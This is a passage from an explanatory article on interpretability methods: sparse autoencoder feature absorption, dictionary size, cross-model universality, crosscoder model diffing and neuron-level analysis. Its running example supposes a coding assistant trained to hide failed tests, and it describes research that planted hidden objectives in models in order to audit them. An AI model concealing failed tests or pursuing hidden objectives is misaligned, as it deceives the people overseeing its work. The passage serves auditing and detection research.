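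In the toy dictionary from the first section, "tree" failed to fire because the dictionary had an extra feature for trees beside sidewalks. Here the dictionary has exactly one feature per concept, and the general feature still develops a gap. The hierarchy causes this, because "lion" never occurs without "starts with L". In a simulation by Chanin and colleagues with four known features, the autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but learned the absorbed version when one occurred only together with another.

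Their clearest case in a real model involves the letter S. They had Gemma-2-2B name the first letters of words, and trained a linear classifier on its activations for comparison. One feature in an early layer seemed to represent "starts with S", but it did not fire on "short", although the model could spell the word. A feature for the word "short" fired instead. This feature's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the classifier's, about a fifth of the main feature's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S".

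Ablating the "short" feature reduced the model's preference for the answer S far more than ablating any other feature. After the researchers removed the classifier's direction from the "short" feature, ablating it no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore using the letter information in this feature.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and found more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. They think their measure underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases in which the general feature does not activate at all and a single other feature has by far the largest effect.

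### The case against canonical units

If a dictionary splits and absorbs features as it grows, it is unlikely to be a definitive list of the model's concepts. Leask and colleagues tested this by moving features between dictionaries of different sizes, a method they call stitching. They used eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2, each with between 768 and 98,304 features, and two for Gemma-2-2B.

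Adding features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one improved the smaller one's reconstruction in some cases and worsened it in others. An improvement means the added feature supplies information that the smaller dictionary lacked, while a worse reconstruction means the same information is now counted twice. Of the 1,536 features in the larger GPT-2 dictionary, 657 had no close match in the 768-feature dictionary, and adding features like these tended to improve reconstruction. One of them fired on "make sure", and its nearest counterpart in the smaller dictionary had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3.

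The remaining features in the larger dictionary had counterparts in the smaller one, so the researchers replaced those counterparts with them. By alternating additions and swaps, they went from 768 features to 12,288, and reconstruction improved on average at each step. This shows that the smaller dictionaries were incomplete.

Some features in the larger dictionaries resembled several smaller ones at once, which is the reverse of splitting. Leask and colleagues explain this with coloured shapes. A dictionary can represent three colours and three shapes with six features, two of which are active for a blue square. A dictionary with nine features can give each combination its own feature, so that only one is active at a time. This is sparser but adds no information.

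To look for such combinations, they trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of a dictionary of 49,152 features. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 entries and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany, and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the original feature out of five 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The parts also resembled the features of a small dictionary trained directly on GPT-2.

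Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size is likely to give a list of features that is unique, complete and atomic, and they advise researchers to choose a size for each task. They are uncertain whether canonical units exist.

The evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete is stronger than the evidence that large ones aren't atomic. The meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the decoder directions, and the rest could include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. A model might also have a separate concept of Einstein whose direction is close to those of related concepts. The decomposition shows that the directions overlap, but not that the model represents one concept as a combination of the others.

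### The atomic theory

In 2026, Peng and colleagues replied that features can vary with dictionary size even if the model does have a fixed set of atoms. Their postulate is that every representation has the form

f(x) = A z(x)

where the columns of A are M fixed directions and z(x) is a list of non-negative strengths, at most K of them above zero. M can be far larger than the number of dimensions, but the directions must be distinct enough for z(x) to be recoverable from the sum.

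The "sidewalktree" example in the first section illustrated one part of the uniqueness theorem, that a shorter list must sometimes use at least 2K directions. Under the same assumption of varied inputs, the theorem also shows that a list of any length must sometimes use at least K directions, and that any list with the same M and K must be the same list in a different order.

But real dictionaries probably have far fewer than M features, and they only approximate the activations. The recovery principle covers this case. It says that a dictionary that is too small will still learn real atoms, starting with the ones that are most common in its training data, and that larger dictionaries will keep these and add rarer ones. For a dictionary of size m, the theorem guarantees recovery of an atom with frequency p if

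p ≥ C · T(m)

where T(m) is the combined frequency of all atoms beyond the m most common and C is a constant. The guarantee is weak. If frequency falls with the square of an atom's rank, quadrupling the dictionary only doubles the number of atoms that are certain to be recovered. In simulations with known atoms, the autoencoders recovered many more.

The basic principle requires that each atom sometimes occur without any given other. "Lion" never occurs without "starts with L", so a separate theorem covers hierarchies. Under this theorem, a large enough dictionary will have one feature that fires whenever the parent concept is present and another for each child. The theorem makes different assumptions from the proof of Chanin and colleagues, which is why the two seem to contradict each other.

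In the "lion" example, both concepts always had a strength of 1. Suppose the letter sometimes has a strength of 0.5 while the animal has a strength of 1. The absorbing feature would then add too much of the letter, and "starts with L" would have to fire at −0.5 to correct it, which an autoencoder doesn't allow. Absorption would therefore cause reconstruction errors. Peng and colleagues assume that strengths vary in this way. They also assume that the number of active features is limited to the true K, with no penalty on activity. When Chanin and colleagues varied the parent's strength in their simulation but kept the penalty, absorption became partial. In one sample where both concepts had a strength of 1, the parent feature fired at 0.22.

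The theory makes three predictions:

1. Many features in a small dictionary will have matches in every larger one.
2. Dictionaries trained on different text will share the features that are common in both.
3. Large enough dictionaries will contain both broad features and their narrower versions, so a broad feature lost to splitting should return as the dictionary keeps growing.

### What the tests found

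Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into a single list of numbers, useful for search, instead of writing a reply. They embedded about 90 million texts and trained dictionaries of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 features, raising K from 32 to 128 as the size increased.

For the first prediction, they counted a feature as persistent if every larger dictionary contained a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. At each of three sizes, they also trained a second Gemini dictionary with a different random seed.

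| Dictionary size | Persistent, Gemini | Persistent, Nemotron | Matched in a second Gemini dictionary of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59% | 51% | 92% |
| 4,096 | 73% | 69% | 87% |
| 32,768 | 48% | 39% | 54% |

The paper's main result is that about 70 per cent of features in dictionaries of 4,096 had matches at all five larger sizes. Features in dictionaries of 32,768 had to match at only two larger sizes, yet a smaller share did. Much of this loss probably comes from the seed rather than the size, because retraining at the same size left 46 per cent of those features without a match (last column). As the theory predicts, common features were more likely to persist than rare ones, though this association was weaker in the smallest dictionaries.

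To test the second prediction, the researchers trained dictionaries of 16,384 features on five mixtures of text. Depending on which two mixtures were compared, 26 to 59 per cent of the features matched. As a baseline they used principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, and at most 15 per cent of those matched. Some of the mixtures shared datasets, which may account for part of the agreement.

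The third test used labels with a known hierarchy: the first letters of words, the countries and continents of cities, and the biological classification of species. For each label, the researchers chose the single feature that detected it best and tested it on new examples. At every level of the three hierarchies, average performance was highest in the dictionaries of 65,536 or 131,072 features.

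Some broad features did disappear and return. The table gives the share of words with each beginning on which the Gemini dictionary's best "starts with a" feature fired:

| Dictionary size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle dictionary, separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" fired on most of the words that the general feature missed, and their decoder directions contained some of the general "a" direction. In the largest dictionary, the general feature and the narrow ones worked together.

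Peng and colleagues use pets to explain the pattern. A dictionary that has only one feature for the topic learns a blend that fires on every pet. With two features, it learns "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", and neither fires on both animals. With three, it can learn "pet", "dog" and "cat" separately.

But K had also risen from 32 to 128 between the middle dictionary and the largest. When the researchers also used a K of 128 for the smaller dictionaries, the dip disappeared, although they didn't repeat this for the size of 2,048 shown in the table. They suggest that too small a K may be the main cause of splitting. The return of a lost feature is therefore weak evidence that increasing dictionary size alone restores lost features.

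### Where the two sides agree

The finding that small dictionaries are incomplete fits both accounts. "Make sure" could be an atom that is too rare for a dictionary of 768 features to include.

The compound features may also be compatible with the atomic theory. In Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries, an average of 35 to 44 features were active per token, even as dictionary size grew more than a hundredfold. If GPT-2 needs more atoms than that for a typical token, the theory predicts compounds like "blue square". Their result would then depend on how many features were active per token and would not hold for every large dictionary.

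Researchers still disagree about whether the gaps can be removed in practice. Peng and colleagues expect larger dictionaries with a suitable K to remove them, but nobody knows the right K for a real model. Chanin and colleagues also found a drawback to raising K. First-letter features missed many cases in dictionaries with few active features, but fired on too many wrong tokens in dictionaries with many. They doubt that tuning dictionary size and sparsity will be enough.

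Other researchers are changing the method instead. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) describes Matryoshka autoencoders as one attempt to resolve absorption. These nest small dictionaries inside a larger one and force the small ones to learn general concepts on their own. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a different definition of an atom, under which neither neurons nor ordinary learned features fully qualify, and reports finding better units in Gemma and Llama models.

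Persistence across sizes, like recurrence across seeds, doesn't prove that a feature is an atom. Peng and colleagues' choice of models also limits how far their results apply to an auditor's dictionary, which describes a chat model's activations token by token. They name residual streams as a natural next test. Their results are a good reason not to treat every feature as an accident of dictionary size, but they don't yet justify assuming that a broad feature in a chat model has no gaps.

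### Reading related features as a group

Chanin and colleagues warn that absorption matters most where a feature has to track a behaviour completely, such as deception. In the coding assistant, a feature for "hiding a failed test" could stop the "concealment" feature from firing in the cases where the auditor most needs it.

The auditor can look for such gaps by collecting labelled cases of concealment on which the broad feature does not fire, and checking which other features fire on them but not on similar honest transcripts. Searching for features with nearly the same direction is not enough, because the feature that absorbed "starts with S" had a similarity of only 0.12 to the classifier's direction. The search should cover several dictionary sizes and more than one K. A small dictionary can help even if most of its features are crude, as when the 512-feature dictionary detected "ab"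 words that the 2,048-feature one missed.

An auditor can use the resulting group as an alarm that goes off whenever any member fires. This catches more cases, but the false alarms add up. Ten features that each fire on 0.1 per cent of honest replies could together fire on as many as 1 per cent, which in the earlier example meant almost 10,000 false alarms a day. The auditor should therefore include only the narrow features that catch missed cases, and measure the whole group's error rates on new transcripts.

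Another way is to add up how much each active feature contributes to the broad feature's decoder direction d:

score = Σ_j z_j (d_j · d)

In the "lion" example, d = a. The "starts with L" feature contributes nothing on "lion", but the "lion" feature contributes 1 × (a + b) · a = 1, so the score is the same as on "lamp". This works because absorption changed the general feature's encoder but not its decoder direction. In a real dictionary, many unrelated features overlap slightly with d and add noise, so this score needs measured error rates too.

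To test an explanation, the auditor has to ablate the whole group of features together. Ablating "starts with L" on the token "lion" changes nothing, because that feature is already at zero and the model still gets the letter from the "lion" feature. The seed experiments of Gerasimov and colleagues also favour working with groups, since separate runs seemed to divide much the same subspace into different features. But ablating an absorbing feature such as "lion" removes information about the animal as well as the letter, so if the model then misspells the word, the auditor still has to show that the missing letter was the cause. Chanin and colleagues did this for "short" by removing the letter direction from that feature and repeating the ablation.

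## Should the same feature appear in other models?

When the auditor retrains a dictionary with another seed or size, the coding assistant stays the same, so a feature that recurs every time could still be a quirk of that network. Finding a "concealment" feature in a separately trained model would make this less likely, since two networks with different initial random weights would have had to develop the same quirk. Bricken and colleagues also value such universality because a feature that recurs across models is a reproducible unit of study, even if the dictionary method partly produced it.

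An auditor is often looking for something only one model has, such as a flaw introduced by its training. Requiring features to appear in other models could exclude what the audit is meant to find.

### Matching features by their activity

Researchers match features within one model by decoder direction, but this doesn't work between models. One model may represent each token with 768 numbers and another with 4,096, and even if both use the same number, the fifth number in one has no connection to the fifth number in the other. Researchers therefore run both models on the same text, record how strongly each feature fires on each token, and pair the features whose strengths correlate best.

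Bricken and colleagues compared features across two one-layer models that differed only in their random seeds. The median correlation between a feature and its closest match in the other model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Matched features usually helped to predict the same tokens too, although correlating their effects across the whole vocabulary could obscure this. In one pair, the features' activations had a correlation of 0.98, but their direct effects on the whole vocabulary had a negative correlation. Both features fire on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations such as "pone.0082392", and both strongly promote the full stop that comes next. Their effects differed only on tokens that were implausible there anyway.

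Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for universality without a dictionary. They correlated every pair of neurons across five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds, using 100 million tokens. Between 1 and 5 per cent of neurons consistently fired on the same inputs as a neuron in another model, and these usually had a clear interpretation. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed such neurons during the training of five GPT-2 models. More than 80 per cent remained universal at later checkpoints, and ablating universal neurons significantly worsened the models' predictions.

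In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) asked whether models of different sizes arrange their features in similar ways. They paired features by activity and discarded pairs that fired mainly on punctuation or spaces, pairs whose strongest tokens had no keyword in common, and pairs in which several features shared a partner. About 20 per cent of the pairs usually remained.

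They compared the decoder directions of these pairs using two measures. Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) measures how closely combinations of coordinates in one model rise and fall with combinations in the other. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares the distances between features in each model, so the score is high if "Monday" is close to "Tuesday" and far from "anger" in both. For middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, the SVCCA score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairs. The RSA score was 0.195, compared with 0.0004 for random pairs.

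Both results are far above chance, but the RSA score means that distances in one model only weakly predict distances in the other. The scores also cover only the pairs that passed the filters, and those filters favour agreement. For the Gemma models, the pairing used 22,500 tokens of text, so a feature that fires once in 10,000 tokens would fire about twice. The study therefore supports universality for common features but provides little information about rare ones.

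More recently, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (*SharedSAE*, 2026) trained one dictionary for four models instead of matching separate dictionaries afterwards. The models have about a billion parameters each and come from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Each has its own encoder and decoder, but all four use the same list of features. The shared dictionary explained 96.6 per cent as much of the variance in the activations as separate dictionaries did. When features were selected separately for each model, the correlation between feature strengths across models was 1.8 times as high as with separate dictionaries matched after training.

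Some of this agreement may come from the training, which requires one model's feature strengths to reconstruct the other models' activations. This can be misleading. An older method in the comparison had the highest correlations when the models selected features jointly, but fell behind the new method when each model selected features on its own. Ognev and colleagues claim only that these four models can share a dictionary, and note that researchers still dispute how far models trained on similar data converge.

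If a feature has no match in another model, the cause may be the dictionaries. Suppose 60 per cent of the assistant's features have a match in a second dictionary for the assistant, and 50 per cent have one in a dictionary for another model. Half of the features seem to be missing from the other model, but most of those might also be missing from the assistant's second dictionary. The amount of training also matters. Lan and colleagues kept 20 to 30 per cent of pairs with public dictionaries, some of them trained on about eight billion tokens, but only 2 to 4 per cent with their own, trained on 100 million. Ghosh and colleagues found a similar dependence on training data within a single model.

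### Shared text or shared mechanism?

The main objection to universality as evidence is that two models may share a feature because they learned from similar text, as the "pone" feature illustrates. Both models learned from the Pile, which contains so many scientific papers that the feature fires on about one token in 5,000. The feature would be useless in a model trained only on novels. Its presence in both models therefore reflects their shared text at least as much as anything general about how networks work. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between models with the same design and data is "the most minimal version of universality". They argue for a deeper kind because other researchers have reported similar features in other models, such as ones for base64 and hexadecimal text, but those models may also have learned from similar text.

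Heap and colleagues suggested that random layers can preserve the sparse structure of text, so even networks that have learned nothing could produce matching features. Lan and colleagues tested this by comparing dictionaries for a trained Pythia-70M with dictionaries for a version with random weights. The similarity scores were very low, so the matches between trained models probably don't come only from structure that any network would preserve. The test would be more convincing with better dictionaries, since those it used were trained on 100 million tokens and only about 1 per cent of pairs survived the filters.

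To test whether trained models agree because they learned the same regularities from the same text, researchers need models trained on different text; a random network cannot show this. They could take two collections with little overlap, such as legal documents and novels, and train two models on each from different seeds. They would then train a dictionary for each of the four models and match the features on a third collection. Suppose 50 per cent of features match between models trained on the same collection. If 45 per cent also match between a legal model and a novel model, the peculiarities of each collection explain little of the agreement, but if only 10 per cent do, they explain most of it. Peng and colleagues partly tested this when they found shared features in dictionaries trained on different text, but all the dictionaries in each comparison described the same model.

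Agreement across unrelated collections would still show only that the models represent the same things. To argue for a shared mechanism, researchers would also have to ablate the matched features in both models and find similar effects on the same prompts.

The objection matters less to an auditor than to a theorist, because a feature that two models learned from the same text is still present in both. To find out what the feature does in the coding assistant, the auditor has to experiment on that assistant.

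### One dictionary for two models

Researchers can also compare models to find out how they differ, which is called model diffing. They usually compare a base model, trained to continue text, with a chat model made by fine-tuning the base model, which means training it further on a smaller and more specific set of examples. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced a tool for this, the crosscoder, in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a note they describe as preliminary.

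A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that reads the activations of both models at once. For each token it computes a single list of strengths z, but each feature has two decoder directions, one for each model:

ĥ_base = Σ_j z_j d_j,base + b_base

ĥ_chat = Σ_j z_j d_j,chat + b_chat

If only the chat model has a feature, the base direction has nothing to contribute and should shrink to almost nothing. Researchers therefore compare the lengths (norms) of the two directions:

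Δ_j = ½ (1 + (‖d_j,chat‖ − ‖d_j,base‖) / max(‖d_j,chat‖, ‖d_j,base‖))

The value is 1 when the base direction has zero length, 0 when the chat direction has zero length, and 0.5 when the two are equally long. For example, chat and base lengths of 2 and 1.9 give 0.525, while lengths of 2 and 0.1 give 0.975. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) call a feature shared if its value is between 0.4 and 0.6, chat-only if it is at least 0.9, and base-only if it is at most 0.1.

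### Shared features that look exclusive

Minder and colleagues found that a standard crosscoder often marks a feature as chat-only when the base model has it too. The cause is the sparsity penalty, which for each feature is proportional to

z_j (‖d_j,base‖ + ‖d_j,chat‖)

This penalty can eliminate a direction that the base model uses, an error they call complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has size 1 in the chat model's activations and 0.4 in the base model's, the feature fires at a strength of 1, and the penalty has a weight of 0.8. Giving the base direction its correct length adds 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 to the loss. Leaving the direction out adds a squared error of 0.4² = 0.16, and no length in between gives a lower loss. The chat direction keeps a length of 0.6. The measure is then 1, so the feature counts as chat-only, although the true sizes would give 0.8.

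In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents the same concept with different features in the two models. Suppose the concept has a direction of length 1 in both. A single shared feature with a strength of 1 has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, before weighting. A chat-only and a base-only feature that fire together also have a total penalty of 2, so training doesn't favor the shared one. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, whose directions had a cosine similarity of 1.

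To detect these errors, they developed a check called latent scaling. It takes the chat direction of a supposedly chat-only feature and finds the multiplier β that makes it fit the base model's activations best:

β_base = argmin_β Σ ‖β z_j d_j,chat − h_base‖²

The sum runs over many tokens. The researchers calculate β_chat in the same way and divide β_base by it. The ratio is close to 0 if the feature is specific to the chat model and close to 1 if both models have it equally. In the shrinkage example it would be 0.4. They also calculate the ratio separately for the part of the activations that the crosscoder reconstructs and the part it misses. Information lost by shrinkage ends up in the missed part, and decoupled concepts are in the reconstruction.

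Minder and colleagues applied the standard crosscoder to Gemma-2-2B and its chat version. It marked 3,176 features as chat-only, but most of them failed this check. The researchers then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which has no length penalty and keeps only the strongest activations across a batch of texts. This design also discourages decoupling, because two features for one concept would take up two of the limited places. Most of its chat-only features passed, including features for false statements by the user, questions about the model's own feelings, and several kinds of refusal.

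The improved features also had the expected effects. The researchers took the 3,176 features with the highest values of Δ, added either the half with the higher values or the half with the lower values to the base model's activations, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Near the start of a reply, the higher half brought the predictions 50 per cent closer to the chat model's own, compared with 6 per cent for the lower half. In the standard crosscoder, the higher half did no better than the lower one. But over full replies, the part of the activations that the two crosscoders failed to reconstruct carried at least as much of the difference between the models as the reconstruction did.

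Crosscoders can also miss features that really are exclusive to one model. A shared feature reduces the reconstruction error in both models, so training favours shared features and learns exclusive ones later. To counteract this, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserve part of the dictionary for each model. In a simulation with known concepts, their version found more exclusive features but also wrongly marked more shared ones as exclusive. They consider this trade-off worthwhile for an audit, where missing a flaw is worse than checking a false lead.

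### Differences as leads

Suppose the developer of the coding assistant rewarded it whenever it reported that every test had passed, and this training created a feature for "hiding a failed test". Models from other developers might have no similar feature. An auditor who kept only universal features would discard it, but one who compared the assistant with its base model might find it among the features that differed most.

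Jiralerspong and Bricken compared models from different developers. They found a feature in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B that controls how closely answers follow Chinese Communist Party narratives, and a feature for American exceptionalism in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In another comparison, they found a feature behind copyright refusals in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, a difference in behaviour they had not known about. When they strengthened this feature, the model refused on copyright grounds to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

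However, most of the features marked as exclusive did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. The results also depended on the seed. The broad Communist Party feature appeared in all three runs, but the American exceptionalism feature appeared in only two. Anthropic warns that a single comparison can produce thousands of unique features. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that exclusive features tend to respond to several unrelated things and to fire often, so many will be difficult to interpret. An auditor therefore needs a way to choose among them, such as searching their descriptions for worrying topics and then steering the model with the candidates.

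Whether a feature counts as unusual depends on the models used for comparison. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, use a panel of four models for this comparison. They train one dictionary on the whole panel, fit a linear decoder that predicts a new model's activations from the panel's features, and train a second dictionary on what the decoder fails to predict. To test the method, they planted hidden objectives, such as promoting an invented dessert brand or defending Ptolemy's epicycles, in a Mistral and a Qwen model.

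Features were ranked by how much more strongly they fired on transcripts that showed the planted objective than on control transcripts. With the method, a feature for the objective came first in all six runs. For Mistral, the best such feature ranked 12th in an ordinary sparse autoencoder and 9th in a crosscoder. These ranks show that the method isolates a planted objective well, but an auditor who doesn't yet suspect the behaviour would have no such transcripts to compare.

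A feature is not suspicious just because it lies outside the panel. On ordinary text, the panel's features left unexplained 59 per cent of the variance in the unmodified Mistral model and 73 per cent in Qwen. Conversely, Wu and Che point out that anything the whole panel shares counts as normal. If all four reference models exaggerated their test results, an assistant that did the same would not stand out.

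An auditor can also compare the weights of two models directly. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes a method that isolates the main direction in which fine-tuning changed the weights, and evaluates it on 56 models with planted behaviours. The method worked much better than earlier methods when the behaviour came from training on synthetic documents, but hardly better than the baseline when it came from training on transcripts.

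### Old features with new uses

A feature that the base model already had may still cause a flaw. Minder and colleagues cite many earlier studies in which fine-tuning mostly adjusted existing abilities instead of creating new ones. The comparisons by Lan and colleagues are consistent with this. About half of the feature pairs between Gemma-1-2B and its instruction-tuned version passed the filters, compared with the usual fifth, and the SVCCA score was 0.84.

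A base model trained on spy novels probably has a "concealment" feature before anyone trains it to write code. The later training could make this feature fire when the assistant reports on its tests, without much change to the feature's direction. The feature's two decoder directions might then be equally long, so the measure would be about 0.5, and an auditor who read only the features exclusive to one model would miss it.

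A crosscoder is poorly suited to detecting such a change because it computes a single strength for each feature on each token, and both models share it. It therefore can't record that a shared feature is active in the assistant but inactive in the base model. It might represent the new activity with a separate chat-only feature, which would make an old concept look new. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish new concepts from old ones that fire on different inputs. Even if a direction is truly exclusive to one model, the other may still have the concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken stress that Llama may understand Communist Party narratives perfectly well without having a direction that corresponds to Qwen's.

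The auditor can look for reused features by applying a single dictionary, trained on the base model, to both models, provided that it still reconstructs the assistant's activations well. OpenAI researchers have compared models before and after fine-tuning in a similar way. If both models read the same 1,000 test reports, and the "concealment" feature fired on 10 of them in the base model and 150 in the assistant, the auditor would have a strong lead, even though the base model already had the feature. Training could also leave the feature's activity unchanged and alter only how later layers respond to it. The counts would be the same in both models, and the auditor would have to steer or ablate the feature in each model to find the difference.

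## Are the model's own neurons better grounded than learned features?

A learned feature comes from a second network, whose seed, size and training data all affect which features it finds. A neuron depends on none of these. It is part of the model, whose weights specify exactly how the neuron responds to its input and which direction it adds. If the auditor found a "concealment" neuron in the coding assistant, a critic couldn't dismiss it as an artefact of a dictionary, but could still object that "concealment" is the wrong description, or only one of several that the neuron needs.

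Researchers moved from neurons to dictionaries of learned features because many neurons seemed to need several descriptions. One neuron, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. During 2026, several groups argued that the field had given up on neurons too early.

### Positive and negative activations

The simple neuron in the first section computes one weighted sum and sets it to zero if it is negative. Many current language models use gated neurons, which compute two. If x is the list of activations entering the layer, then

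g = w_gate · x

u = w_up · x

a = SiLU(g) × u

and the neuron adds a × w_down to the residual stream. The function SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. So g works as a gate, while u sets the strength and sign of the activation. With g = 4 and u = 3, the activation is 11.8, and with u = −3 it is −11.8. If g is −4, the gate is closed and the activation stays within about 0.2 of zero for either value of u.

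A gated neuron can therefore subtract its direction as well as add it. Suppose the coding assistant has a neuron whose gate opens on text about software tests, with u positive when the tests pass and negative when they fail. A reader who mixed its strongest positive and negative examples would see both passing and failing tests, and might conclude that the neuron had no clear meaning.

The two signs can also respond to unrelated things. When the gate is well open, SiLU(g) is close to g, so

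a ≈ g × u = ¼ [(g + u)² − (g − u)²]

The first square is large when x lies along w_gate + w_up, and the second when x lies along w_gate − w_up. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, report that these two directions are roughly perpendicular, so inputs that produce strong positive activations need not resemble those that produce strong negative ones. They count each neuron as two units, one for each sign.

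### Circuits made of neurons

Some earlier comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that these comparisons used the outputs of a feed-forward block, each of which mixes contributions from all the block's neurons. When they used the neurons' own activations instead, they needed about a hundredth as many units to explain the same behaviour.

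They measured this with circuits. A circuit is a small set of units that reproduces the model's behaviour on some task while researchers hold all the other units at their average activations. The task was to choose the right verb form after openings such as "The parents" or "The athlete that the managers like". If m is the logit of the right form minus the logit of the wrong one, then

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_ablated) / (m_model − m_ablated)

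where m_ablated is the value when every unit is at its average. If m is 6 for the whole model, 1 with everything ablated and 5.5 for the circuit, the faithfulness is 4.5/5, or 0.9. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons brought it close to 1, and ablating those neurons removed nearly all of the model's preference for the right form. Circuits built from sparse autoencoder features were no smaller. Part of the improvement came from a better way of estimating which neurons matter.

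Arora and colleagues also traced how the model names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The method returned 257 neurons, and they chose 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's activations altered the model's top answer for every group except "state". On most of 50 similar questions, rescaling a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

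The paper concedes that such circuits still contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. The 23 neurons were also hand-picked, so they are weak evidence of how readable the other 234 are. A circuit's small size doesn't show that each of its neurons has a single meaning, because a neuron that helps choose a verb may do something else on other text.

### How many jobs does a neuron have?

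*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that in Qwen3-32B roughly 90 per cent of neuron poles (a pole is one sign of a neuron) have one main job and another 7 per cent have two related jobs. Researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. Cammarata earlier helped to start OpenAI's automated interpretability project, which in 2023 judged about 1.7 per cent of GPT-2's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

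Cammarata blames the older results on weak tools and badly designed networks, not on superposition. Cammarata argues that many neurons that still look like mixtures began by detecting one thing and came to detect related things during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

The 90 per cent figure comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata warns that it depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one thing. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Whether that is one job or three matters to a theory of how networks learn, but either way an auditor using the neuron to detect the Titanic gets false alarms from steam engines.

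Goodfire followed the essay with a more systematic study of one mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In such a model, a router sends each token to a few of many small feed-forward blocks, called experts. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) removed the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations each time the model ran, and its loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

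They then grouped each neuron's important activations into modes, according to which earlier neurons activated the neuron and which later ones used its output. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for example, also had a rare mode for tornadoes.

Finally, AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in several ways. Given a description, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This test is lenient, like the detection tests for learned features, because random text contains few near misses. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens.

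A simulation test is more demanding, because it connects the description to the model's behaviour. The researchers ablated a neuron and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. They then filled in the missing activations with values a language model had predicted from the description. For strong activations, this repaired 73 per cent of the damage they considered repairable, which a merely plausible description would not have done.

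Anyone repeating these tests on another model should include random directions, as Tigges and colleagues did. Bolukbasi and colleagues found patterns in random directions of BERT about as often as in its coordinates. Their result doesn't apply directly to gated neurons, because those coordinates were a layer's outputs, the kind of unit that made neurons look bad in earlier circuit studies.

### Which neurons, and on what text?

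The pruning result depends on the model. inneratom-ai, an account on the forum LessWrong, posted a study of 23 open models that fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9 per cent and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token. As inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, reports, larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them:

| Model family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token |
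|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Goodfire's model also has a shared expert that processes every token, and the pruning left it untouched. If its neurons are included, the share of neurons kept rises from about 8 to about 18 per cent. inneratom-ai adds that in two other mixture-of-experts models, expert neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. When a standard clustering method grouped the same tokens instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not repeated this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

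These numbers are consistent with individual neurons having clear functions, but they rule out reading everything that matters in a large model's answer, even for one token. The 2.9 per cent is also an average over ordinary text, so it could hide a rare but important effect.

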